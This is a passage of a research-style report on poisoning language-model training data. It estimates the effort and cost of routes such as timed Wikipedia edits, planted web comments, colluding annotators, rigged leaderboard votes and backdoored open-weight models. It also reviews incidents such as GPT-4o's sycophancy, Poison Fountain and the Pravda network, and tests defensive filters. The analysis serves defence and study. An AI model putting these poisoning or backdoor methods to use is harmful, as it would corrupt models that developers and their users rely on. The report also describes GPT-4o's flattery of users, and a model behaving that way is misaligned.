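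At that rate, an attacker would need to make about 3,850 edits in roughly a day to get 250 altered articles into a snapshot. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to plant their gibberish backdoor. Limits on editing and bans on suspicious accounts would probably stop one person from doing this, and Carlini and colleagues say such factors would keep a real attacker below their estimate. But someone who wants to change what a model learns about a minor company needs only a few articles, and can try again if an editor removes the change before the snapshot.

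Wikipedias in smaller languages are often easier targets. Of the 35 other Wikipedias in the analysis, 22 were more exposed than the English one, and estimated exposure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. A small encyclopedia takes less time to copy, so an attacker can predict the timing more easily. Multilingual datasets also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes. Copying articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90% of them if editors need 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism. Delaying each snapshot by a day and applying trusted editors' repairs would cut the remaining vandalism to a fifth. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues do not report that Wikimedia adopted either change.

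### Comments on other people's web pages

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open dataset used for Olmo 3. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues examined a much larger target, the comment sections of ordinary websites, and estimated how often a planted comment would get through crawling, text extraction and filtering.

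They took 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive of late 2025 and processed them with the public tools behind Dolma 3. To avoid harming real websites, they replaced comments in the saved pages with their own text, which averaged 37.5 words.

| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment remains when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% |
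| The page passes the filter for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

Multiplying the five figures gives 0.13% of the crawl, which Graf and colleagues note is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. But to reach that share, an attacker would have to comment on every page in the crawl that has comments, which nobody could do.

About 6,300 comments would be enough to get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset, because about 4% of comments on pages that have them survive the remaining stages (0.719 × 0.055). Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to target 100,000 to 1 million pages. That count includes the many pages without comments, which an attacker would skip, so the number of comments is a better measure of the effort.

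There are several reasons to think the real number is higher. The comments that the researchers replaced had already passed each site's spam filter and moderators, and a new comment might not. In a separate count of pages with comments, fewer than a quarter accepted comments from people without an account. Comments are also much shorter than the documents that Souly and colleagues used. If the amount of poisoned text matters more than the number of documents, matching their 420,000 tokens with comments of about 50 tokens would take 8,400 comments in the dataset and some 213,000 on the web. Posting that many would call for automated software and give site owners far more chances to notice.

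The attacker doesn't need to know which pages a developer will copy, and knowing the filters helped little. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, using the public filters' results as feedback, but this did not significantly improve the comments' chances of surviving filtering. One likely reason is that the filters judge whole pages, so the wording of one short comment hardly affects the result. Knowing a developer's sources might help more, because an attacker could concentrate on them. Graf and colleagues also expect less widely used languages to be more exposed, because an attacker needs less text to make up a large share of what is available in them.

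Paying for advertisements failed as a way to get poisoned text into the crawl. The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots in the crawl and found no text advertisements. Browsers load most advertising separately from the page, so the crawler never records it.

Some developers also have a language model rephrase web text before training. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, but gibberish survived in 1.2% and a trigger string in 6.7%. An attacker who writes opinions in ordinary prose therefore has an advantage over one who needs exact strings to survive.

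### Whether the comments would bias a finished model

Poison that enters the dataset may still have little effect. Graf and colleagues pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included statements favouring one brand over a rival. They then trained the models on clean instruction examples and checked which brand each model gave the higher probability in new comparisons.

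With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model preferred the attacker's brand 71.5% of the time before instruction tuning, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After tuning, the poisoned model's rate fell to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for the clean one. The smallest model kept more of the bias after tuning, at 63.9% compared with 56.5% for a clean model of the same size. Poison without labels marking questions and answers looks most like an ordinary comment, but the largest model trained on it showed no bias after tuning.

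The researchers also used far more poisoned data than a commenter could supply. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so 0.1% corresponds to roughly a million comments in the dataset, or about 26 million on the web. The poisoned data was also repetitive, since they used only 40 different examples for each pair of brands.

This conflicts with the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose models still favoured the promoted products after alignment training. The two groups used different instruction data, and Graf and colleagues tested only three pairs of brands, so neither result is conclusive. Still, the newer result is a reason for caution about this route. Comments can probably reach a pretraining dataset, but it is much less certain that they would change the opinions the finished chatbot expresses.

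### Four annotators out of seventy

A paid annotator doesn't have to get past a crawler or a quality filter. Wu and colleagues mention a safety dataset of about 330,000 pairs that came from only 70 annotators. If they shared the work equally, each handled about 4,700 pairs, and any four together handled about 18,900, or 5.7% of the total. Four people who know each other, or one person with four accounts, could handle that share.

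That is more than the roughly 16,500 labels that Wang and colleagues flipped to make a model's answers longer, but annotators can flip labels only on the pairs they receive. If the shorter answer were better in half of those pairs, the four annotators could flip about 9,400 labels, many of them on pairs whose answers are nearly equal in length.

Collecting several opinions on each pair makes the attack much harder. Suppose three of the 70 annotators, chosen at random, label each pair and the majority decides. The four dishonest ones control the result only if at least two of them get the same pair. There are 54,740 ways to choose three people from 70, and 400 of these include at least two of the four:

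400 / 54,740 = 0.73%

Majority voting cuts the dishonest annotators' influence from 5.7% of the labels to 0.73%, or about 2,400 pairs. Controlling more than 5% would then take about ten dishonest annotators. However, the developer pays three times as much for each label, and voting also hides honest disagreement, which is a loss when the question is about taste or politics.

The attack costs the annotators nothing, because the developer pays them while they do it. The main obstacle is getting hired, though a political group or a company could instead approach people who already have the job.

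### Votes on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a public website, ranks models by the votes of visitors, who compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues used an offline simulation to estimate that roughly a thousand votes could change the ranking. They could tell which model had written an answer more than 95% of the time. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), Min, Pang and colleagues reduced the number to hundreds, testing their method against about 1.7 million past votes. The method needed fewer votes because it used comparisons that did not include the favoured model, since every vote also affects the ratings of models outside the comparison.

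The site already had bot protection, rate limits on voting and checks for malicious users. While working with Huang and colleagues, its developers began adding logins and more tests to tell people from programs.

These votes can become training data. The operators have published tens of thousands of conversations with their votes, and in 2024 a public competition used about 55,000 of them to train models that, like reward models, predict which answer a voter will prefer. This doesn't show that any commercial chatbot has learned from rigged votes, and the number of votes needed to change the leaderboard is a poor guide to the number needed to affect training. A tiny shift can reorder closely ranked models, but a thousand votes are only 0.06% of 1.7 million. Wu and colleagues needed 0.3% in their most successful attack on a language model, which used a dataset full of duplicate answers.

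The training attack would be easier than promoting a model on the leaderboard in one respect, because the attacker doesn't have to work out which model wrote which answer. Someone who wants future models to sound more conservative, or to recommend a certain product, can read the two answers and vote for the one that does, so hiding the models' names doesn't prevent the attack. As with votes in a chat product, the voter chooses the question but has to wait for a model to write the desired answer.

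### Retraining an open model for under $100

In one of the cheapest attacks reported in 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an open-weight model without touching anyone else's dataset. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) describes her as a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and an advocate for the security company Semgrep. Priyadarshini reported in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (2026) that the attack took her about an hour and cost less than $100. According to *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, the behaviour hidden in the model could let an attacker run code on a victim's computer or steal data.

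An attacker of this kind downloads a model, retrains it and offers the altered copy to others. Because she has the weights and runs the training, she doesn't have to guess how the developer will filter the data or what later training will undo. She can also test the result and retrain until it works. The low price therefore applies to changing a model the attacker already holds, and isn't evidence that an outsider could bias OpenAI's or Google's data for $100.

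Her employer, Semgrep, draws the same distinction in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which lists poisoning training data and hosting a maliciously retrained model as separate ways to introduce a backdoor. In *Trained to betray* (2026), Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues also name both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) as threats to coding agents.

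Other demonstrations support the claim that retraining is easy. Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes using LoRA to plant a backdoor in five open models with different architectures. The models inserted malicious code only in particular software projects and otherwise behaved normally.

Attackers also need less skill than before. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* that researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook universities told Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 what backdoor they wanted. The AI agents then inspected and edited the weights of small models that read images and text. An attacker still needs access to the weights for this, but no longer has to understand them. Each backdoor cost less than $30, needed no training data, and changed as little as 0.0003% of the weights.

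The hard part is persuading people to use the altered copy, and impersonation is one way to do it. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a Hugging Face repository copied the description of an OpenAI privacy tool word for word and reached the site's trending list before Hugging Face disabled it. The repository delivered password-stealing software rather than a poisoned model, but a poisoned model could attract users the same way.

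Someone who downloads a poisoned model has few ways of finding out. Semgrep wrote in July 2026 that no reliable method existed for detecting such backdoors, though in February Microsoft (2026) had published research that it hopes will lead to a practical scanner. An altered model could also affect other people's training data if a developer used it to write example answers, as many developers do with open models. The attacker would again depend on someone choosing the altered copy.

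### The routes compared

The figures in the table are estimates based on the published attacks and the calculations above. For Wikipedia and web comments, the volume is the amount needed to get 250 altered pages, or as much poisoned text as Souly and colleagues used, into a dataset. Neither amount is known to be enough to bias a model's opinions.

| Route | Knowledge | Access | Money | Volume | What stops it |
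|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expired domains | The published list of addresses | Ownership of lapsed domains | Up to $60 a year for 0.01% of LAION-400M | About 40,800 images at that price | Hashes, if the person downloading checks them |
| Timed Wikipedia edits | The snapshot schedule | The ability to edit articles | Little beyond time and accounts | About 3,850 edits | Editing limits, bans, random copying order, a delay before release |
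| Web comments | Only that developers crawl the web | Open comment forms or accounts | No published estimate | About 6,300 to 213,000 comments | Moderation, required accounts, leaving comments out of the extracted text |
| Paid annotation | The content of the pairs | A job as an annotator | None; the developer pays the attacker | About 4,700 pairs per person in the example | Several annotators per pair, checks on identity |
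| Leaderboard votes | Which answer serves the attacker's aim | A visitor's vote | No published estimate | Hundreds to a thousand to change a ranking; unknown for training | Logins, bot detection, limits on voting |
| Retraining an open model | The weights, which are public | An account to publish the copy | Under $100 | One model, which others must choose to use | Downloading from the original publisher, removal by the hosting site |

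## Incidents and campaigns outside the laboratory

Activists, a propaganda network and at least one journalist have tried to change what chatbots tell people, mostly by putting false text on the web. The best-documented successes changed the text a chatbot looked up when answering, not its training data. News reports often call both "poisoning", which makes the evidence for attacks on training data look stronger than it is.

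### Poisoned training data and poisoned search results

Many chatbots search the web before they answer. In this process, called retrieval, software finds pages that match the question and copies passages into the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a false page affects only users whose questions bring it up, and only while it stays in the search results. If a developer trains the model on the same page, the false claim can alter the weights and reach users even when the chatbot doesn't search.

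An attacker who poisons search results also needs much less knowledge than one who poisons training data. They can ask the chatbot about the subject the day after publishing a page and rewrite the page if it didn't work. An attacker who poisons training data has to wait for the next model to see whether the attack worked.

Speed and the sources an answer cites are good clues to which of the two has happened. The most direct test is to ask again with search switched off, though not every product allows this.

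*Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) describes a BBC technology journalist who published a false web page about his own talent for eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI products were repeating the claim. Despite the title, these products almost certainly retrieved the page rather than trained on it, because no developer collects a page, trains on it and releases the new model in a day. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the journalist described more harmful cases. One AI answer about a medical product relied on a fake study that a company had put online, and others took financial advice from sponsored content. Companies can apparently bias some answers in their own favour without altering training data.

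### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

The clearest case of user feedback changing a deployed model involved no attacker. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI first blamed GPT-4o's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). It later explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the GPT-4o update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought the votes had probably amplified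 the problem, since users sometimes favour answers that agree with them.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the developer combines two signals into one reward:

reward = (1 − w) × main signal + w × vote signal

Suppose also that a flattering answer scores 0.5 lower than an honest one on the main signal but 1 higher on the votes. If w is 0.3, the honest answer leads by 0.05. If w is 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.1, so training now rewards flattery even though users vote the same way. OpenAI does not give its actual weights, and a voter who wanted to bias the model could not know them.

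The episode confirms that ordinary users' votes can enter a major product's training and help change its general manner. It also shows that routine testing can miss such a change. OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and launched anyway. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

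The GPT-4o episode is much weaker evidence that a few people could do the same on purpose, because the votes reflected a taste that very many users shared. If users cast 10 million votes and prefer the agreeable answer 52% of the time, agreeable answers gain a surplus of 400,000 votes. Someone casting 100 votes a day would need about 11 years to supply that many. Someone with a narrower goal, such as praise for a minor company, would face far less competition from honest voters. Experiments with simulated votes suggest that such a bias is possible in small models, but the GPT-4o episode is not evidence for or against it.

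### Poison Fountain

In January 2026 a group launched Poison Fountain, a project that aims to damage AI models through their training data. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the project offers links to a practically endless supply of corrupted text, and that website owners hide these links in their pages so that AI companies' crawlers will follow them. The text is reportedly computer code with logic errors and other bugs. On its website, the group cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's view that machine intelligence threatens humanity, and says it wants to inflict damage on such systems in response.

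An unnamed member of the group claimed to the technology site The Register that its members work for major US AI companies. The source has an obvious reason to make the group sound formidable, but if the claim is true, the people preparing the poisoned data may know how those companies collect and filter code, which hardly any outsiders know. The website owners who distribute the data need only add a link, so neither "insider" nor "amateur" would describe the whole project well.

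Nobody is known to have measured any effect on a model. Landymore notes that it is unclear how many site owners will take part or whether AI companies can easily filter out the bad code. The finding that a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor is weak evidence that the project will work, because the project's code apparently has no trigger and must have an effect despite all the working code in the corpus. Even if the project succeeded, it would probably make a model worse at programming rather than change its values.

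### A false death in a search summary

The Reddit forum r/poisonai tries to get AI systems to repeat nonsense. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* dates its creation to January 2026 and gives examples of its posts, including one about regulators classifying vanilla soy lattes as three-bean soup. Members reply to such claims as if they were true. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) put its following at 46,000 in August. (AdNews calls the forum r/poison, but Reddit's spokesperson uses the longer name in the same article.)

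A popular story on the forum is that US Vice President JD Vance died of rabies. In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI answer feature, Search Assist, gave users the false answer that Donald Trump had also died of rabies, on June 7. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the answer cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo fixed the result and said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked".

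Retrieval explains this far better than training does. DuckDuckGo says on its help pages that Search Assist scans the web, writes an answer from what it finds and links to one or two sources. The company relies on other companies' models, and *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) lists several from Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. Dellinger was writing on June 25, 18 days after the supposed death. For training to be the cause, one of those companies would have had to collect the story, train on it and release a new model within those 18 days, and DuckDuckGo would have had to adopt it. DuckDuckGo also corrected the answer quickly, although it does not control how those companies train their models.

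Several accounts don't clearly separate training data from the web pages a model reads when it answers. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated entry, refers to "poisoned training or input data". AdNews wrote that the model "absorbed" the story. Tom's Guide reported that the answer drew on Reddit, but neither of the sources the answer cited was a Reddit page. Most likely, the story spread on Reddit and reached the answer through the WKNA49 article.

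The people behind the false article didn't need to know anything about the models. The wording of the question also helped them. A published screenshot shows somebody asking when Trump died of rabies, and honest websites publish little about that, so the false article was an unusually good match. A question about the president's health would have brought up many accurate reports.

Posts on r/poisonai could still end up in a future model's training data, but accurate pages about Trump would vastly outnumber the false ones. Reddit told AdNews that it has taken no action against the forum because the content is clearly satire. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that brands do something functionally similar, which they call optimisation, when they try to appear in AI answers.

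### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is the largest known campaign and the most disputed. It consists of about 150 websites that, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), only republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. A France 24 report in the AI Incident Database puts the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone seems to read them, and The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 daily visitors for one of the sites. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots instead of people, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

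A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated them 33% of the time. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of prompts or its rules for classifying answers, that some prompts were obscure and designed to get around safety filters, and that the 33% figure combined answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

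Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test, putting 13 prompts to four chatbots four times in each of two countries, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers, but only four of those used the link to support a falsehood. All 34 came from the ten prompts about narrow or obscure claims rather than the three about widely debunked ones. They concluded that the main cause was data voids, which are subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so a search finds mostly unreliable ones.

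That is a reasonable account of the links, but it doesn't rule out an effect on training. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming should have produced references to the network on all kinds of questions. But a link in an answer normally comes from a live search, and a model trained on Pravda articles could repeat their claims without citing anything. Gemini gave about two thirds of the answers that supported false claims, while nearly all the links to Pravda sites came from Copilot, so the links cannot explain most of the false answers. Training data or the model's own invention might explain them, but the study, which its authors call preliminary, cannot establish which.

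Someone may be manipulating the answers even where there is a data void. They can exploit the void by filling a neglected subject with false pages, and may have created it by inventing the subject.

Later audits tested different things and have produced very different rates. The research group ISD looked for any content attributed to the Russian state, including openly state-owned media. The think tank Demos tested claims from a single sanctioned organisation founded by the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin, as InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) chose subjects that mainstream media had hardly covered. The newest and by far the largest audit, summarised in Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), generated its questions automatically from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about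 Ukraine.

| Audit | Test | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false Pravda stories, ten chatbots | Repeating the story | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 13 prompts, four chatbots, 416 answers | Supporting a false claim | 5% |
| ISD | 300 queries in five languages | Including Russian state-attributed content | 18% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 3,000 answers from five models | Supporting or amplifying the organisation's claims | About 17% |
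| GDI, October 2026 | 128 answers from each of two models, on data voids | Repeating contested or false claims | 70% and 71% |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 questions, five models, nearly 90,000 answers | Matching a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

The choice of questions probably accounts for much of the spread. ISD found Russian sources in almost a quarter of answers to queries designed to draw out pro-Russian views, but in just over 10% of answers to neutral ones. The 70% and 10% figures can both be right. Suppose 2% of questions fall into a data void and get a false claim 70% of the time, while the rest get one 5% of the time. The overall rate is then 6.3%.

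Greene and Shapiro's estimate is the best available for the typical user. Their rate was even lower for questions that did not start from propaganda, and more than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it. In an earlier version of their paper, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), they criticised previous audits for using few questions and ignoring the randomness in models' answers. GDI's figure is more relevant to someone who asks about a neglected subject, which is also where an attacker would have the most success.

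These rates don't measure how much, if at all, the network has changed a model's weights. Where the reports describe a mechanism, it is usually retrieval. Demos describes a Mistral model that confirmed a false story about Ukrainian officials and cryptocurrency, citing the sanctioned organisation's own article. It calls the tactic "RAG poisoning", after retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from retrieved text. GDI likewise describes models searching for a subject and finding only the sites that cover it.

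The network is large enough to matter for training if its pages reach the training data. At 500 tokens each, 3.6 million articles would contain 1.8 billion tokens, or 0.018% of a corpus of 10 trillion. Medical misinformation measurably affected the small models of Alber and colleagues at a smaller share, 0.001%. But the network's articles are copies of other people's text, and developers usually remove duplicates before training. Researchers could learn more by counting the network's pages in open datasets. They could also ask models about its stories with search switched off, and compare models whose training data ends before the stories appeared with models whose data ends after.

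### Why the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of someone deliberately poisoning a deployed model's preference or instruction data. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o mentions no manipulation of the votes, and the campaigns all worked through web pages.

This is only slightly reassuring, because a small bias is hard to find. Suppose a clean model recommends a certain brand in 2% of relevant answers and a poisoned one does so in 4%. A tester would need about 1,140 answers from each model to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection). If the tester didn't know which brand to check and tested 1,000 of them, that would take over a million answers from each model, and around 50 unaffected brands would look suspicious by chance. Even GPT-4o's flattery, which was obvious to users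 within days, got through OpenAI's tests.

Finding a bias does not show who caused it, because dishonest raters and honest raters with the same taste produce similar labels. Even with all its own records, OpenAI could say only that each of several changes may have contributed to its model's sycophancy.

Outsiders also depend on what companies choose to publish. A developer that discovered a few thousand false labels could generally delete them and retrain without telling anyone. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected a subtle change, and that its release notes gave too little information.

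How much weight to give the absence of reported successes depends on the attacker. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a given kind of attack has succeeded. If a success would become public 80% of the time, hearing of none should lower that estimate to about 17%. If it would become public only 5% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 49%. Activists such as the members of r/poisonai want an audience and would probably boast of a success, so their silence about trained models is some evidence that they have not had one. A company or government that had quietly paid a few annotators would have good reason to keep it secret, so silence is much weaker evidence that this has not happened.

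## Whether filtering and other defences make expertise necessary

Most of the experiments described so far made no attempt to remove the poison, but real developers filter their data. If getting past a working filter takes expertise that the attack itself does not, amateurs may succeed only against undefended models, and defences should stop simple attacks more often than sophisticated ones. Tests on preference labels show little sign of this, but filters do much better against crude backdoors in instruction data.

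### Filters on preference labels

Wu and colleagues tried several general-purpose defences against their label-flipping attacks. In spectral outlier removal, the developer takes the numbers a model uses to represent each example, finds the direction in which they vary most across the dataset, and deletes the examples furthest along it. In high-loss removal, the developer trains a model on all the data, deletes the examples it fits worst, and trains again.

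The ALIBI defence keeps all the data. The developer adds random noise to the labels, then uses Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each noisy label is to be right. In a simplified version, the noise flips each label with 25% probability. If answers A and B were equally likely to win beforehand, a noisy label for A justifies only 75% confidence in A, so training aims for a 75% chance of A winning instead of 100%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the label stops widening the gap between the two rewards once the gap reaches ln 3, or about 1.1, so no single label, true or false, can push the reward model very far.

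ALIBI worked best on product reviews. When the attacker flipped 10% of the labels, it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about 60% for promotion and 40% for demotion. It also helped with two of the three simulated robots. In the Atari games, all the defences had limited effect, and spectral removal was generally useless. For the language model, where the attacker flipped only 0.3% of the labels, none of the three defences made a significant difference, and the attack still succeeded nearly every time.

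On neural networks, only the simple resemblance rules worked despite the defences, and they include nothing meant to evade a filter. To apply the rule, the language-model attacker needed the dataset and a reward model, but didn't need to know anything about the defence.

High-loss removal failed even though the developer in this test knew how many labels were false and deleted one and a half times as many pairs, or about 135 for 90 false labels. This is probably because honest preferences are noisy too. The clean reward models of Baumgärtner and colleagues disagreed with more than a quarter of honest labels. At that rate, a dataset of 30,000 pairs would contain over 7,500 such honest labels, which makes 90 false ones hard to identify by their loss.

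ALIBI probably failed for a different reason. It weakens every label by the same amount, so it helps most when honest labels on similar pairs outnumber the false ones. The language-model dataset had so many duplicate answers that the attacker could flip most of the comparisons the target answer had lost. If most labels around the target are false, they still outweigh the honest ones after all the labels are weakened equally.

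### Why methods from image recognition miss the poison

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested similar filters on models trained with DPO, including spectral removal, which had worked well on image classifiers. A poisoned image carries a small pattern and a wrong label. Because the pattern is the best clue to that label, the network amplifies it in its last layers. This separates the poisoned images from the clean ones in the model's internal representation, so the developer can find them.

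The language models showed no such separation, even when 5% of the pairs were poisoned and the backdoor worked. This may be because the trigger has to lead to harmful answers about burglary, privacy and many other subjects, rather than to a single wrong class, so the poisoned pairs have little in common apart from the trigger. In an attack without a trigger, the poisoned pairs contain the same text as honest ones, with only the label reversed.

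Pathmanathan and colleagues also grouped the pairs by their training gradients, because poisoned data had formed separate groups in earlier work. Some groups consisted mostly of poisoned pairs, but each of these contained only one to five pairs, while the dataset had roughly 2,100 poisoned pairs.

Deleting the 10% of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poison, whether the attacker had chosen the pairs at random, by score or by gradient. Deleting the 10% with the lowest loss caught 60% of the poison chosen by score, but did poorly against the other two kinds. In this test, then, the attacker who had trained a private copy of the model was easier to catch than one who had picked pairs at random. The informed attacker's backdoor might still have worked, because removing 60% of 2,100 poisoned pairs leaves about 850, or 2% of the dataset, and half that many score-selected pairs had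 been enough for a strong backdoor.

The failure of high-loss removal makes sense if the model learns the poison easily. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) reports a similar result for poison that teaches a model to refuse certain requests. Its training set had 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned. Deleting the half with the highest loss removed only 48% of the poison, about as much as deleting half at random would. A refusal is easier to learn than a full answer, so the poisoned examples did not have unusually high loss.

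### Filters that do stop simple attacks

The objection has much better support for backdoors in instruction data. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, computed the gradient that each example would produce in a model's output layer and measured how evenly it spread over different directions. Their measure is normalised entropy:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₖ ln pₖ) / ln k

Zhao, Xu and colleagues score each training example by how evenly its gradient's strength is spread across the gradient's k strongest directions. With two directions, a 90:10 split scores 0.47 and an even split scores 1. They argue that a poisoned example has to teach both the ordinary task and the link between trigger and response, which spreads its gradient more widely, so they delete examples with high scores before training.

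They tested this on four question-answering datasets and four standard attacks, with 10% of the data poisoned. The filter found every poisoned example and reduced the attack success rate to zero in all 16 combinations. It also removed a lot of clean data. On one dataset, more than 40% of the examples it removed were clean, although the trained model's accuracy barely fell. Two older filters, which group similar examples, also reduced the attack success rate to zero or close to it.

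GradSentry's results are about as good as a developer could want, but the four attacks it was tested on were easy to detect. All four taught the model to add the same line with a malicious link to its answers, and a text search would easily find a line repeated in a tenth of the dataset. An attacker who has a chatbot write a different favourable remark about a company in each example leaves no such line, so GradSentry's results don't show that filters stop this kind of bias.

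Some filters catch only the most obvious triggers. The weakest defence that Zhao, Xu and colleagues compared deletes words that make a sentence unusually improbable. When the trigger was a style of writing instead of an odd word, 93% to 99% of attacks still succeeded. *BhashaGuard* (2026) describes a related filter that deletes whole training examples with unusually high perplexity, meaning that a language model gives their text a low probability. In one test, on judging sentiment in Hindi, this filter reduced the attack's success rate from 66% to between 40% and 45%, depending on the language model that computed the perplexity. Fluent prose has low perplexity, so a good writer has an advantage against these filters without knowing anything about them.

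Even strong filters can fail. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, report poison that survived eleven data-level defences across different models.

An attacker can also respond to a filter by adding more poisoned examples. According to Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples that a model trains on matters more than their share of the data. If 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor, the attacker needs to submit 2,500 when a filter catches 90% of them and 25,000 when it catches 99%. This assumes that the filter catches documents more or less independently. If they all share the flaw that the filter detects, adding more won't help. Otherwise, an attacker with patience or money can still carry out the attack without more expertise.

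### A limit that holds for every attacker

In the defence for log-linear DPO by Yang and colleagues, the developer deletes the K pairs whose labels could do the most damage if flipped, where K is the largest number of flips the developer expects. The flips that remain can then shift the average training gradient by at most:

K × δ / (N − K)

N is the number of pairs, and δ is the largest shift that flipping any one of the remaining pairs could cause. With 160,000 pairs and an allowance for K = 1,600 false labels, the limit is about 0.01 × δ. It holds whichever labels the attacker flips, up to K of them, so within this model even an expert attacker cannot exceed it. However, the defence loses informative clean pairs, and the guarantee fails if the attacker flips more than K labels.

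The experiments show less than the theorem might suggest. Yang and colleagues flipped 48,000 labels and measured how far the trained model's behaviour was from that of a model trained on clean data, with zero meaning identical. Trimming reduced the distance from 0.155 to 0.018 when the attacker flipped the pairs with the highest possible impact, which is unsurprising because the developer had deleted exactly those pairs.

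A second attacker chose flips that would push the model towards a particular target. Here, trimming reduced the distance by only 9.3%, from 0.130 to 0.118, compared with an otherwise identical defence. In this case, the more carefully planned attack kept most of its effect. But both attackers needed to know the model's features, so the comparison doesn't show whether experts do better than amateurs.

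### Limiting what each person can change

Developers can also restrict access to the data, which works without anyone having to spot a false label. Wu and colleagues recommend recruiting many annotators who each label a small share of the data, and collecting several labels for each pair. A service that trains on user votes could cap how many it counts from each account. If it uses 100,000 votes and the cap is 20, an attacker needs 50 accounts to supply 1% of the votes.

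Majority voting helps a great deal when honest raters agree with each other, as in the example of four dishonest annotators out of 70. In a large pool where 5% of labellers are malicious, the chance that at least two of three randomly chosen labellers are malicious is much the same:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%

With five labellers per pair, the chance of a malicious majority falls to about 0.1%.

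But one malicious vote can also decide the label of a pair when the honest raters are split. Suppose the malicious labellers always vote for answer B. The table shows how much they raise the share of pairs labelled B, in percentage points.

| Honest raters who prefer A | One label per pair | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 60% | 3.0 | 4.4 |

Voting gives strong protection when nearly everyone agrees which answer is better, such as when one reply is obviously dangerous. On a divisive political question, it slightly increases the attackers' influence, because a few votes can change the result when raters are almost evenly split. A political slant is also one of the aims that an ordinary rater could most easily pursue.

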